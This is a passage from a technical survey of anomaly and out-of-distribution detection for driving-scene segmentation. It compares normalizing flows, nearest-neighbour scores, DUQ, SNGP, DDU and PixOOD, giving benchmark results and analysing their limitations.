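GMMSeg clearly beats the Mahalanobis distance on the same architecture, but the comparison changes both the number of Gaussians and the training, so it does not separate their effects. Liang and colleagues isolated the training in a second experiment. When they trained the Gaussians with the classification loss too, AP on Lost & Found fell from 43.5% to 17.7%, while mIoU on Cityscapes hardly changed (from 81.1% to 81.0%). This is direct evidence that good classification does not ensure a useful density.

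### A flow on the segmenter's features

Blum and colleagues proposed a more flexible density model, Learned Embedding Density. They fit a normalizing flow to features of an existing DeepLabV3+ segmenter without retraining the segmenter. The Cityscapes training images supply about 22 million feature vectors at a spacing of 16 pixels. Each of the flow's 32 steps transforms some of the features using the others, normalizes them and reorders them.

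The features must be taken before the activation function that sets negative values to zero. Otherwise, a feature that was negative for all training pixels would always be zero, and a density model can assign unlimited density to a constant. Blum and colleagues note that such features made training highly unstable.

They also fit separate flows to several layers. The layers have different numbers of features, so their log densities are on different scales. Blum and colleagues therefore take the negative log density $N_l$ at each layer $l$ and subtract its average over the training features:

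$$\bar N_l(z)=N_l(z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_l(z_i).$$

The score maps from the different layers are resized and then combined in one of two ways. Taking the minimum flags a pixel only if it looks unusual at every layer. A weighted average can count some layers more than others, but a logistic regression has to learn the weights from validation images that contain anomalies.

The table shows AP on the Fishyscapes test sets. The two Web sets contain pasted objects that Blum and colleagues collected from the internet in different months.

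| Score | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% | 2.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 3.5% |
| Flow, one layer | 40.9% | 61.2% | 30.4% | 3.0% |
| Flow, weighted average | 57.2% | 73.2% | 40.4% | 4.7% |
| Flow, minimum | 62.1% | 78.9% | 41.9% | 4.3% |

Combining layers accounts for much of the flow's success. With one layer, it beats nearest neighbours only on the March images.

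The drop from March to June suggests that the flow partly detects the pasting. Between the two sets, Blum and colleagues made the pasted objects more realistic by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. AP for the minimum fell by 37 points, while AP for softmax entropy did not change. The June set also used new objects, but if these had been harder to recognise as unknown, AP for softmax entropy would probably have fallen too.

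The flow does badly on Lost & Found, where the obstacles are real instead of pasted in. When the minimum is used to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flags 47.2% of the ordinary ones. Blum and colleagues point to the obstacles' small size and to scenes that differ from Cityscapes, such as industrial areas and large car parks.

Scene type seems to matter more than obstacle size. *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata, 2023) lists an AP of 61.7% for the same flow on SegmentMeIfYouCan's version of Lost & Found, which evaluates only the road area. The images are not identical to those in the Fishyscapes version, but the gap suggests that most of the false alarms in that version lie off the road. Scene type could also explain the flow's 0.8% on the obstacle track, where road surfaces are often unfamiliar,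 whereas Lost & Found used the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

### Why a flow can find novel inputs likely

A flow can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving an unfamiliar input a higher density than familiar ones. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) demonstrates this with flows trained directly on images. A flow trained on ImageNet photographs assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers and celebrity faces than to ImageNet photographs.

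The cause lies in the coupling layers that make up such a flow. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and changes $b$ to

$$b'=(b+t(a))\odot e^{s(a)},$$

where a small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from $a$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer adds the sum of the entries of $s(a)$ to the log density. A large scale therefore raises the density, unless it also makes $b'$ large and hence unlikely under the standard Gaussian. The flow avoids this penalty if $-t(a)$ is a good prediction of $b$.

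If the prediction is off by 1 for each value of $b$, the best scale is $s=0$. If the error is only 0.1, the best scale is $s=\ln 10\approx2.3$, which leaves $b'$ the same size and adds 2.3 to the log density for each value, or 2,300 over 1,000 values. Log density increases most for plain images, since a pixel surrounded by black pixels is probably black whatever the object is. The layers can also pass information to each other, so that a later layer recovers the part it is supposed to predict.

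Training on more images of the same kind would not necessarily fix this, because the training objective does not determine where else the density should be low. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that agrees with it on every training point but is arbitrarily high at any chosen set of OOD points. Both fit the training data equally well, so the flow's architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns.

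Using features instead of pixels helps but does not remove the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an ImageNet classifier. In every test, ID images had a higher density on average than OOD images. AUROC was close to 100% with house numbers or celebrity faces as the ID data, but only 73% with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD.

High dimension can also make density scores miss unknown objects, even with a single Gaussian. In a standard Gaussian with 256 dimensions, the log density at the centre is on average 128 higher than at a random sample, although almost no samples lie near the centre. If the network gives a plain unknown surface average values for every feature, the surface will score as more familiar than nearly every known object.

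Blum and colleagues show a failure in which an unknown object's features lie close to those of known pixels. They could not tell whether the segmenter mapped both to nearly the same features or the flow was too inflexible to separate them.

### A flow on the energy

Gudovskiy and colleagues avoid modelling a long feature vector. Their method, FlowEneDet, gives the flow only two numbers per pixel, both computed from the energy $E$:

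$$z=\big[-E,\;\log(1-e^{-E})\big].$$

The second number is real only if $-E$ is negative, but $-E$ is often well above zero for ordinary logits, so the formula cannot apply to them directly. Both numbers depend only on $E$, so the second adds no new evidence about the pixel. The flow's convolutions add context by combining the energies of neighbouring positions. An extended version also gives the flow 32 averages of the segmenter's features.

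Training also differs from ordinary density estimation. Gudovskiy and colleagues train the flow to distinguish Cityscapes pixels that the segmenter classifies correctly (positives) from pixels it misclassifies and "void" pixels, which belong to none of the 19 classes (negatives). The training data therefore includes some objects outside the known classes, although they come from the same street scenes.

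On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test set, the extended version reached an AP of 50.2% and an FPR95 of 5.2%, compared with 4.3% and 47.2% for Learned Embedding Density. On the Static set, its AP was slightly worse (61.1% against 62.1%) and its FPR95 was much worse (32.0% against 17.4%). FlowEneDet also uses a newer segmenter, SegFormer, and averages the scores of three image sizes, so the gain on Lost & Found does not come from the flow alone.

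A comparison on one segmenter, without this averaging, shows more clearly what the flow adds. With DeepLabV3+ on the Lost & Found validation images, AP was 25.8% for the plain energy score, 37.1% for the basic version of FlowEneDet and 28.7% for the extended version, which adds features. The added features therefore lowered AP on DeepLabV3+, but on SegFormer they raised it slightly, from 39.9% to 42.2%.

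### Nearest neighbours at every position

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid fitting a density, but they need a manageable set of stored vectors. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox keep 100,000 feature vectors from the training images, selected separately for each class to cover the variety within it. Random selection works almost as well if the set is large enough.

For each position of a new image, they find the three nearest stored vectors $r_{(1)},r_{(2)},r_{(3)}$ and average the Euclidean distances:

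$$s=\frac13\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert f-r_{(j)}\rVert_2 .$$

They enlarge the map of distances to the image size and can then add the segmenter's energy at each pixel. To put both on a similar scale, they use the extreme values found on the training images:

$$S=\frac{s}{s_{\max}}+\frac{E-E_{\min}}{E_{\max}-E_{\min}} .$$

The next table gives AP on RoadAnomaly and on StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes with 250 kinds of unknown object. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are convolutional networks, while MiT-B2 and ViT-S are transformers.

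| Encoder | RoadAnomaly: energy | RoadAnomaly: neighbours | RoadAnomaly: both | StreetHazards: energy | StreetHazards: neighbours | StreetHazards: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% | 23.9% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0% | 40.9% | 46.7% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 26.6% |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 37.4% |
| ViT-S | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 18.2% | 45.7% | 43.9% |

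Nearest neighbours work far better on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Better segmentation does not explain this, because the ViT-S segmenter has a lower mIoU on Cityscapes than the ConvNeXt-T one (72% against 81%). Combining the scores helps the convolutional networks most, but with ViT-S it adds almost nothing on RoadAnomaly and lowers AP on StreetHazards.

The best transformer features come from inside self-attention, the step that passes information between positions. Each position has a query, a key and a value, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. On RoadAnomaly, the last layer's keys gave an AP of 85.4% with the larger ViT-B, compared with 71.6% for the layer's final output. The gap was larger with MiT-B2 (76.0% against 48.6%).

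Galesso and colleagues suspect that part of the advantage comes from attention heads, which process separate groups of features. They tested this by changing the number of groups while keeping the total number of features the same. With ViT-S, going from one head to six raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 45% to 80%, but mIoU also rose from 63% to 71%. ConvNeXt-T gives cleaner evidence, because dividing its features into three groups raised AP from 31% to 44% while mIoU fell by one point. Six groups gave only 34%, and even the best grouped ConvNeXt-T remained far behind the transformer.

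Small obstacles are still a weakness. Using ViT-B and the combined score, Galesso and colleagues reached an AP of 88.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track but 72.7% on its obstacle track. They attribute the weaker results on small objects to the feature map's low resolution. Low resolution matters less for large objects. MiT-B2, for example, did well on RoadAnomaly with a map of only 40 × 23 positions.

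### Memory and running time

The table compares the memory and computation that Gaussians and nearest neighbours need. It assumes 19 classes, four bytes per number and 768 features, the size of a ViT-B key, except for GMMSeg, which uses 64 features. The last column gives the number of main multiplications for one map position.

| Density model | Numbers stored | Memory | Multiplications per position |
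|---|---|---|---|
| GMMSeg, five diagonal Gaussians per class | 12,160 | 49 KB | 12,000 |
| Gaussians with a tied covariance | 604,000 | 2.4 MB | 600,000 |
| Gaussians with one covariance per class | 11.2 million | 45 MB | 11 million |
| 100,000 nearest-neighbour references | 76.8 million | 307 MB | 77 million |

Keeping all 22 million vectors that Blum and colleagues extracted would take about 68 GB at this feature size. Even with 100,000 references, an exact search over a map of 80 × 45 positions takes about 280 billion multiplications per image. Of the four encoders in the nearest-neighbour table, ResNet-50 needs the most computation, with 1,024 features per position. MiT-B2 needs about an eighth as much because it has half as many features and a quarter as many positions. Storing fewer references also makes the search faster but lowers AP.

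A flow replaces the stored vectors with network weights, and its memory use and speed depend on the size of the input and of the network. The basic version of FlowEneDet adds 0.15 MB to a 94 MB SegFormer and slows it from 5.2 to 4.1 frames per second. The extended version adds 7 MB and slows it to 3.6 frames per second. The 50.2% AP on Lost & Found required running the extended version at three image sizes, which reduced the speed to 0.9 frames per second. GMMSeg slows its segmenter by about 6%, from 14.2 to 13.4 frames per second.

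## Can training stop unknown objects from mapping onto known features?

A density score can flag an unknown object only if the network gives it features unlike those of known objects, and ordinary training does not require this. Suppose a network receives each object's height-to-width ratio and a rating of how leafy it looks, from 0 to 10. Cars average (0.4, 0) and pedestrians (2.8, 0). A network that keeps only the ratio separates the two classes perfectly. But a fallen tree at (0.4, 10) has a feature value of 0.4, the same as the car mean, so its Mahalanobis distance from the car class is zero. A normalizing flow or a nearest-neighbour search on this feature would also fail, because the network has discarded the leafiness rating that distinguishes the tree from a car.

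van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse. It is worse than the earlier two-class example, where the logits ignored a shift of thirty standard deviations that the features still contained. A follow-up study, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021), shows it happening in a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

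However, it is often correct for a network to ignore part of its input. In an example from the 2020 paper, the label depends only on the first of two inputs, and a new case has an extreme value of the second. That value should trigger a warning if the second input is a medical measurement, but the network should ignore it if the input is the temperature on a distant planet. A driving network should ignore a car's paint but not a tree's leaves, and it can't learn this distinction from the labels "car" and "pedestrian".

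### Keeping different inputs apart

The main remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. If $h$ maps an input $x$ to its features, the two-sided Lipschitz condition is

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad L_1>0 .$$

The upper bound stops a small change in the input from moving the features far, and the lower bound stops different inputs from sharing the same features. The one-feature network above satisfies the upper bound with $L_2=1$ but violates the lower bound, because the tree and the average car are 10 units apart but have the same feature value.

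Spectral normalisation controls the upper bound. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a limit $c$ after a training step, the method scales the matrix down until its norm equals $c$. This alone cannot prevent collapse, since a matrix of zeros also satisfies the limit.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If $g_l$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $\alpha<1$, it can cancel at most that share of the difference between two inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, apply this to a network of $M$ such blocks and obtain

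$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^M,\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^M .$$

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. A ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so with $\alpha=0.5$, $L_1$ is 0.000015 and $L_2$ is 657. With $L_1$ this small, the network could still map a tree to nearly the same features as a car.

Real networks often do not meet the proof's conditions. Engineers can set $c$ above 1, and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, can stretch distances again. In the 2021 study, van Amersfoort and colleagues found stretching factors of up to about 12 in the batch-normalisation layers of trained ResNets, so they normalised those layers as well. The lower bound also cannot hold for every pair of images, because no continuous function can map millions of pixel values to 1,024 features without giving some different images the same features.

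Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore require the condition to hold only for realistic inputs, and for a distance that reflects meaning. Spectral normalisation, however, uses the Euclidean distance between pixel values. By that measure, moving a large car a few pixels sideways can change an image more than adding a small obstacle to the road.

### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty methods need only one pass through one network. The usual alternative, an ensemble, combines several separately trained networks and takes several times as much computation to run.

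Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method in van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. For features $f(x)$, a learned matrix $W_c$ and a centre $e_c$ with $n$ entries, the score for class $c$ is

$$K_c=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W_cf(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

It is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score suggests an unknown input. The centres are running averages of the training features. To discourage collapse, the training loss includes the gradient penalty

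$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_cK_c\big\rVert^2-1\Big)^2 ,$$

which is smallest when the summed score changes at a fixed rate as the input changes.

This penalty does not rule out collapse. A function equal to the first measurement in the tree example has a gradient of length one everywhere, so it would incur no penalty even though it does not depend on leafiness. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect at right angles to the gradient and that they cannot fully explain why it works. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as OOD images, it raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, close to the 93.3% of a five-network ensemble. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and each pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27.

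DUQ is hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer. The layer passes the features $h(x)$ through fixed random weights $W$ and $b$ to produce $D$ numbers, from which it computes the logits and their variances:

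$$\Phi=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wh(x)+b),\qquad \ell_k=\Phi^\top\beta_k,\qquad \operatorname{var}_k=\Phi^\top\Sigma_k\Phi .$$

Here $\beta_k$ holds the learned output weights for class $k$, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how uncertain those weights are. The variance should grow with distance from the training features, which makes the class probabilities less confident.

On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for a ten-network ensemble. Its accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 96.0% for the ordinary network and 96.6% for the ensemble. On corrupted images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.0 points for SNGP, 15.3 for the ordinary network and 8.7 for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD data, the area under the precision–recall curve was 83.5% for the ordinary network, 85.9% with spectral normalisation alone, 88.7%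 with the new output layer alone and 90.5% with both.

Adding training data can lower SNGP's variance even in regions the data doesn't cover. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on data with a gap in the middle, its uncertainty inside the gap was very high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low as in regions with data. More driving footage could therefore make SNGP more confident about objects that the footage never showed.

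Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, train a residual network with spectral normalisation, then fit one Gaussian per class to its features $z$, each with its own covariance. The score is the total density

$$p(z)=\sum_c p(c)\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

In DDU, a low feature density suggests an unfamiliar input. A high density with a high softmax entropy suggests a familiar but ambiguous one, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 3 or an 8. Apart from its regularised training, DDU is the usual model with one covariance per class, so it has the same problem with rare classes.

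The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. All rows except the last use a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| DDU without spectral normalisation | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
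| Five-network ensemble (entropy) | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian density on VGG-16 | 89.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% |

DDU roughly matches the ensemble. Spectral normalisation accounts for about half of DDU's advantage over softmax entropy on house numbers, but only about a fifth on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The residual connections seem to matter more, since the density does much worse on VGG-16, which has none. However, VGG-16 is also a less accurate classifier, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. Spectral normalisation helped more when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, raising AUROC against Tiny-ImageNet from 78.1% to 83.1%.

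The gains were modest on larger images. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, a collection of OOD photographs chosen to be difficult. DDU beat the better ensemble score but was still far from reliable, with an AUROC of 59.4% against 55.5% on a ResNet-50 and 63.2% against 58.0% on a wider version.

### Versions for segmentation and detection

DDU extends easily to segmentation. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) treat every pixel as a separate sample and fit one Gaussian per class for the whole image. They justify this by showing that the means of one class at two distant positions were much closer together than the means of different classes. Using one Gaussian per class takes less memory than storing separate means for every position, as Angus and colleagues did.

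With DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL-VOC, DDU had a mean IoU of 78.5%, the same as the ordinary segmenter and an ensemble of three. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for the ensemble and 1,577 for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network five times with random units switched off. At most thresholds, DDU was also better at marking correct pixels as certain and wrong ones as uncertain. In one image, the density was low across a large mislabelled patch, while softmax entropy was high only along the patch's edges. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the study does not show how well DDU finds unknown objects.

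Latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty (LDU), by Franchi and colleagues, is closer to DUQ. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) describes how LDU replaces the last layer with one that measures Euclidean distances to learned prototypes. Extra losses shape the features and prototypes and relate the distances to the network's errors. Gasperini and colleagues' CertainNet estimates uncertainty in object detection without repeated random passes through the network.

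### Dusk, rain and wrong labels

The strongest evidence against these methods in driving scenes comes from *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Postels, Segu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty score separates correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones as conditions change. One test added noise, blur and other artificial corruptions to Cityscapes. The other trained models on midday scenes from the CARLA simulator, then tested them as the sun set and the rain grew heavier.

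The table shows mean IoU for images without these changes. AUROC is the probability that a wrongly labelled pixel gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly labelled one. MIR, an earlier method by Postels and others, trains the network so that an added decoder can rebuild the input from the network's hidden activations, then fits a Gaussian mixture to those activations.

| Method | Cityscapes: mean IoU | Cityscapes: AUROC | CARLA: mean IoU | CARLA: AUROC |
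|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 50.3% | 81.5% | 42.2% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 50.6% | 84.6% | 41.0% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 52.5% | 83.5% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 51.9% | 83.3% | 42.4% | 85.3% |
| DDU | 50.5% | 73.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| MIR | 50.4% | 72.9% | 41.2% | 74.4% |

DDU scored below chance on CARLA, giving correct pixels slightly higher uncertainty than wrong ones. DUQ did not converge on segmentation. SNGP and softmax entropy performed equally well on CARLA, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy.

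Some researchers argue that the features contain information unrelated to whether a label is correct. A wet road at dusk may look unlike any road in the training images and still be easy to label as road. Conversely, a pixel on a familiar kind of boundary can have ordinary features and still get the wrong label. SNGP avoids much of this problem because its uncertainty comes from the class probabilities.

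This test does not measure the detection of unknown objects. Postels and colleagues accept that density methods can detect them well, and cite the flow of Blum and colleagues as evidence from driving scenes. But that flow's AP was under 5% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which weakens this evidence. A score that rises across the whole image at dusk would also make an unknown object harder to pick out.

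Postels and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether regularisation reliably prevents collapse. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers as OOD images, their version of DDU reached an AUROC of only 66.3%, compared with the 97.9% that Mukhoti and colleagues reported. The two groups used different residual networks, and Postels and colleagues' classifier was 88% accurate, compared with 96% for Mukhoti and colleagues', so differences in training may explain much of the gap. When Postels and colleagues varied the regularisation strength on rotated digits, only MIR clearly ranked its errors better as regularisation increased.

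The methods are still fast at test time. In measurements on CIFAR-10, DDU took 0.49 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary network. Training took twice as long with DDU and about three times as long with DUQ.

### Reading layers that have not collapsed

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that DUQ and DDU both require changes to the model, so an engineer cannot simply add them to a finished detector. An alternative is to leave the detector unchanged and read layers that still separate unknown objects from known ones. Lee, Park and Kang found that the last backbone stage outperforms the layers after it, which supports this approach.

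*SAFE*, by Wilson and colleagues, chooses its layers using the argument about residual connections. A ResNet-50 contains four residual convolutions followed directly by batch normalisation, one at the start of each main stage. For each detected object, the method pools the features from these four layers inside the object's box and joins them into one vector. A small network then classifies the vector as known or unknown.

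To train this small network without unknown objects, Wilson and colleagues distort the training images:

$$x_o=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_xJ),$$

where $J$ is the detector's loss. Each pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The small network learns to tell the features of the distorted objects from those of the originals, so it is a classifier and not a density model.

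With BDD100K as ID data and MS-COCO as OOD data, the method accepted 32.6% of OOD detections at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID ones, compared with 44.3% for VOS. One of the remaining errors was an aeroplane that the detector labelled as a vehicle. Regularisation might not have helped there, since an aeroplane on the ground shares features with a truck.

Wilson and colleagues also compared sets of layers, with PASCAL-VOC as ID data. The table gives AUROC.

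| Layers used | OpenImages | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| One other layer, chosen at random | 75.3% | 68.1% |
| Sixteen other layers, chosen at random | 73.0% | 67.3% |
| The 12 other residual layers | 91.3% | 81.9% |
| All 60 convolutional layers | 89.9% | 81.3% |
| The four selected layers | 92.3% | 80.3% |

The choice of layers clearly matters, but the four layers are not the only good ones. The 12 other residual layers do slightly worse on OpenImages and slightly better on MS-COCO. Wilson and colleagues did not measure how well each layer preserves distances, so the results are consistent with their explanation but don't confirm it.

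Their other reason for choosing these layers suggests a different explanation. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the training data, so inputs with different statistics can cause abnormally large activations. A change of camera or photo collection can have this effect even when every object is known. This would help explain why the method's AUROC fell by 28 points when Lee, Park and Kang took known and unknown objects from the same collection.

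### Neural collapse

Feature collapse, which puts an unknown object among the features of a known class, is different from neural collapse, which concerns known objects. In neural collapse, the features of each class contract towards the class mean late in training, and the class means become equally far from one another. The classifier's weights also line up with these means, so the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

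Neural collapse can help a density score. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observe that a known image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD image's distances to the means are more alike. They therefore add the variance of these distances to the Mahalanobis score. For example, if ten class means are all a squared distance of 100 from each other, a known object exactly at one mean has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, which gives a variance of 900. An unknown object equally far from all ten means has a variance of zero.

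To derive bounds on this variance, Kim and Yoon assume that every known object lies within a radius $\epsilon$ of its class mean and that the means are a distance $K$ apart, with $\epsilon<K/2$. They report that the added term improved on earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the assumptions apply only to known objects. If the fallen tree's features match the car mean, its variance is also 900, and the added term cannot distinguish it from a car.

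Whether tighter classes help depends on how training moves the features of other objects. Suppose car features have a standard deviation of 1 along some axis and a tree's features lie 6 units from the car mean, for a squared distance of 36. If training shrinks the whole axis tenfold, the squared distance is still 36, because Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the cars' own spread. If training shrinks only the cars' spread tenfold, the squared distance rises to 3,600. If training also moves the tree's features to the car mean, the squared distance drops to zero, however tight the car cluster is.

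The two findings are thus compatible in practice, although their idealised forms conflict. Complete neural collapse would give all cars identical features, which the lower Lipschitz bound rules out. The bound preserves the difference between two cars as strictly as an equally large difference between a car and a tree, but a good detector should keep only the difference between the car and the tree.

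There is also some evidence that tightening the classes can encourage feature collapse. DUQ's loss pulls varied images of each class towards one centre, and van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that this is why AUROC was so much lower without the gradient penalty. Kim and Yoon tested image classifiers, so it is unclear which effect is stronger in a driving detector. Training a detector also pushes many unlabelled objects into a single "background" class, which is unlikely to form one tight cluster.

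## Do frozen self-supervised features give better scores?

Regularised training is meant to keep a network from discarding features such as a tree's leaves, but an engineer can also take features from a backbone trained without class labels, such as DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3. DINOv2 learned to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image and to predict the content of hidden patches. Both tasks reward features that describe whatever is in the picture, including leaves. If the engineer freezes the backbone and fits only a density model to its features, training on the 19 Cityscapes classes cannot change them. Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to whole images in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation*.

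Self-supervision makes feature collapse less likely but does not rule it out. Training a network to match different crops also makes it ignore some differences, and no lower Lipschitz bound guarantees that those differences are harmless.

### Objects the backbone has already seen

*Finding Dino* (2024) reports that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. A set that large almost certainly includes the animals and furniture that are absent from the driving labels and serve as unknown objects in road benchmarks. Methods built on DINOv2 may need no example outliers to fit their density models, but the backbone has probably learned from pictures of similar objects.

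The results are still valid, because a car could use the same backbone. But an AP measured on dogs and sofas may overstate how well the method would flag an object that rarely appears in photographs, such as a machine part fallen from a lorry.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, chose pretrained backbones partly because the backbones' training data did not include the test images. The training data may still have included other pictures of the same kinds of object. A direct test of whether this affects the scores would compare unknown classes that are common in the pretraining images with ones that are rare or deliberately removed. Neither PixOOD nor SAFe, the two main methods below, comes with such a test.

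### How PixOOD works

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2024) divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and uses a frozen DINOv2 transformer to compute 1,024 features for each. A small network trained on Cityscapes labels turns these features into class logits.

PixOOD also summarises the training features of each class by up to 1,000 representative vectors. Let $d_{ik}$ be the Euclidean distance from training vector $i$ to representative $k$, and $\beta_k$ a learned width. The representatives minimise

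$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k w_{ik}\left(\frac{d_{ik}}{\beta_k}+\log\beta_k\right),\qquad w_{ik}=\frac{e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}} .$$

Lowering $\tau$ during training gradually ties each vector to its nearest representative. The loss uses plain distances instead of the squared distances in K-means, the standard clustering method, so a stray vector 10 units away counts as 10 rather than 100. A representative that attracts too few vectors restarts at a random training vector.

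Each patch then has two numbers per class, its logit and its distance to the nearest representative. PixOOD fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to these pairs for known patches and assumes a very broad Gaussian for unknown ones. The ratio of the two densities, $r$, measures how familiar the patch is. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest unknown patches for any given rate of rejecting known ones, provided both densities are correct. The density for unknown patches is a guess, so this result isn't guaranteed.

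The final score is one minus the share of the class's training patches with a ratio of $r$ or lower. A score of 0.95 means that 5% of those patches look at least as unusual. This calibration can fail in fog or in an unfamiliar city.

Combining the logit with the distance works much better than using the distance alone. In tests limited to the road area of three datasets, average AP was 73.9% for softmax confidence, 81.1% for the distance alone and 94.8% for the full method. Using a single mean per class instead of 1,000 representatives gave an average AP of 88.1%.

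The results also depend on which classes each patch is compared with. The 94.8% comes from comparing patches only with road and sidewalk, which also makes buildings and sky look anomalous. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this version's AP was 93.6% on the road area but 9.6% on the whole image. In an extended version of the paper, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) therefore add a unified score, which fits one Gaussian to the largest logit and the smallest distance over all classes. Its AP was 81.2% on the road area and 69.4% on the whole image.

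### Patches and small obstacles

PixOOD resizes images to a width of 1,792 pixels, so one patch covers about 16 × 16 pixels of a Cityscapes-sized image. Even with self-supervised features, the 0.3 m box in the earlier example, seen at 60 m, fills at most 39% of a patch.

Vojíř and colleagues reduce the problem by enlarging the feature map before scoring it, instead of enlarging only the finished score map. Enlarging the features twofold raised average AP from 92.1% to 94.2%, and enlarging them sevenfold raised it to 94.8%. This lets them score the blended features between two patches, although interpolation adds no new detail. They train only on patches with more than 90% of their pixels in one class. At test time, PixOOD must still score mixed patches, and it often leaves holes in large anomalies or flags too much around them.

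de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, compared small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose patches are 16 pixels wide. On the road area of Lost and Found, AP was 87.5% with DINOv2 and 78.9% with DINOv3. On railway images with added obstacles, DINOv3 did better at a width of 1,792 pixels (56.8% against 43.6%) but much worse at 640 pixels (10.6% against 39.5%).

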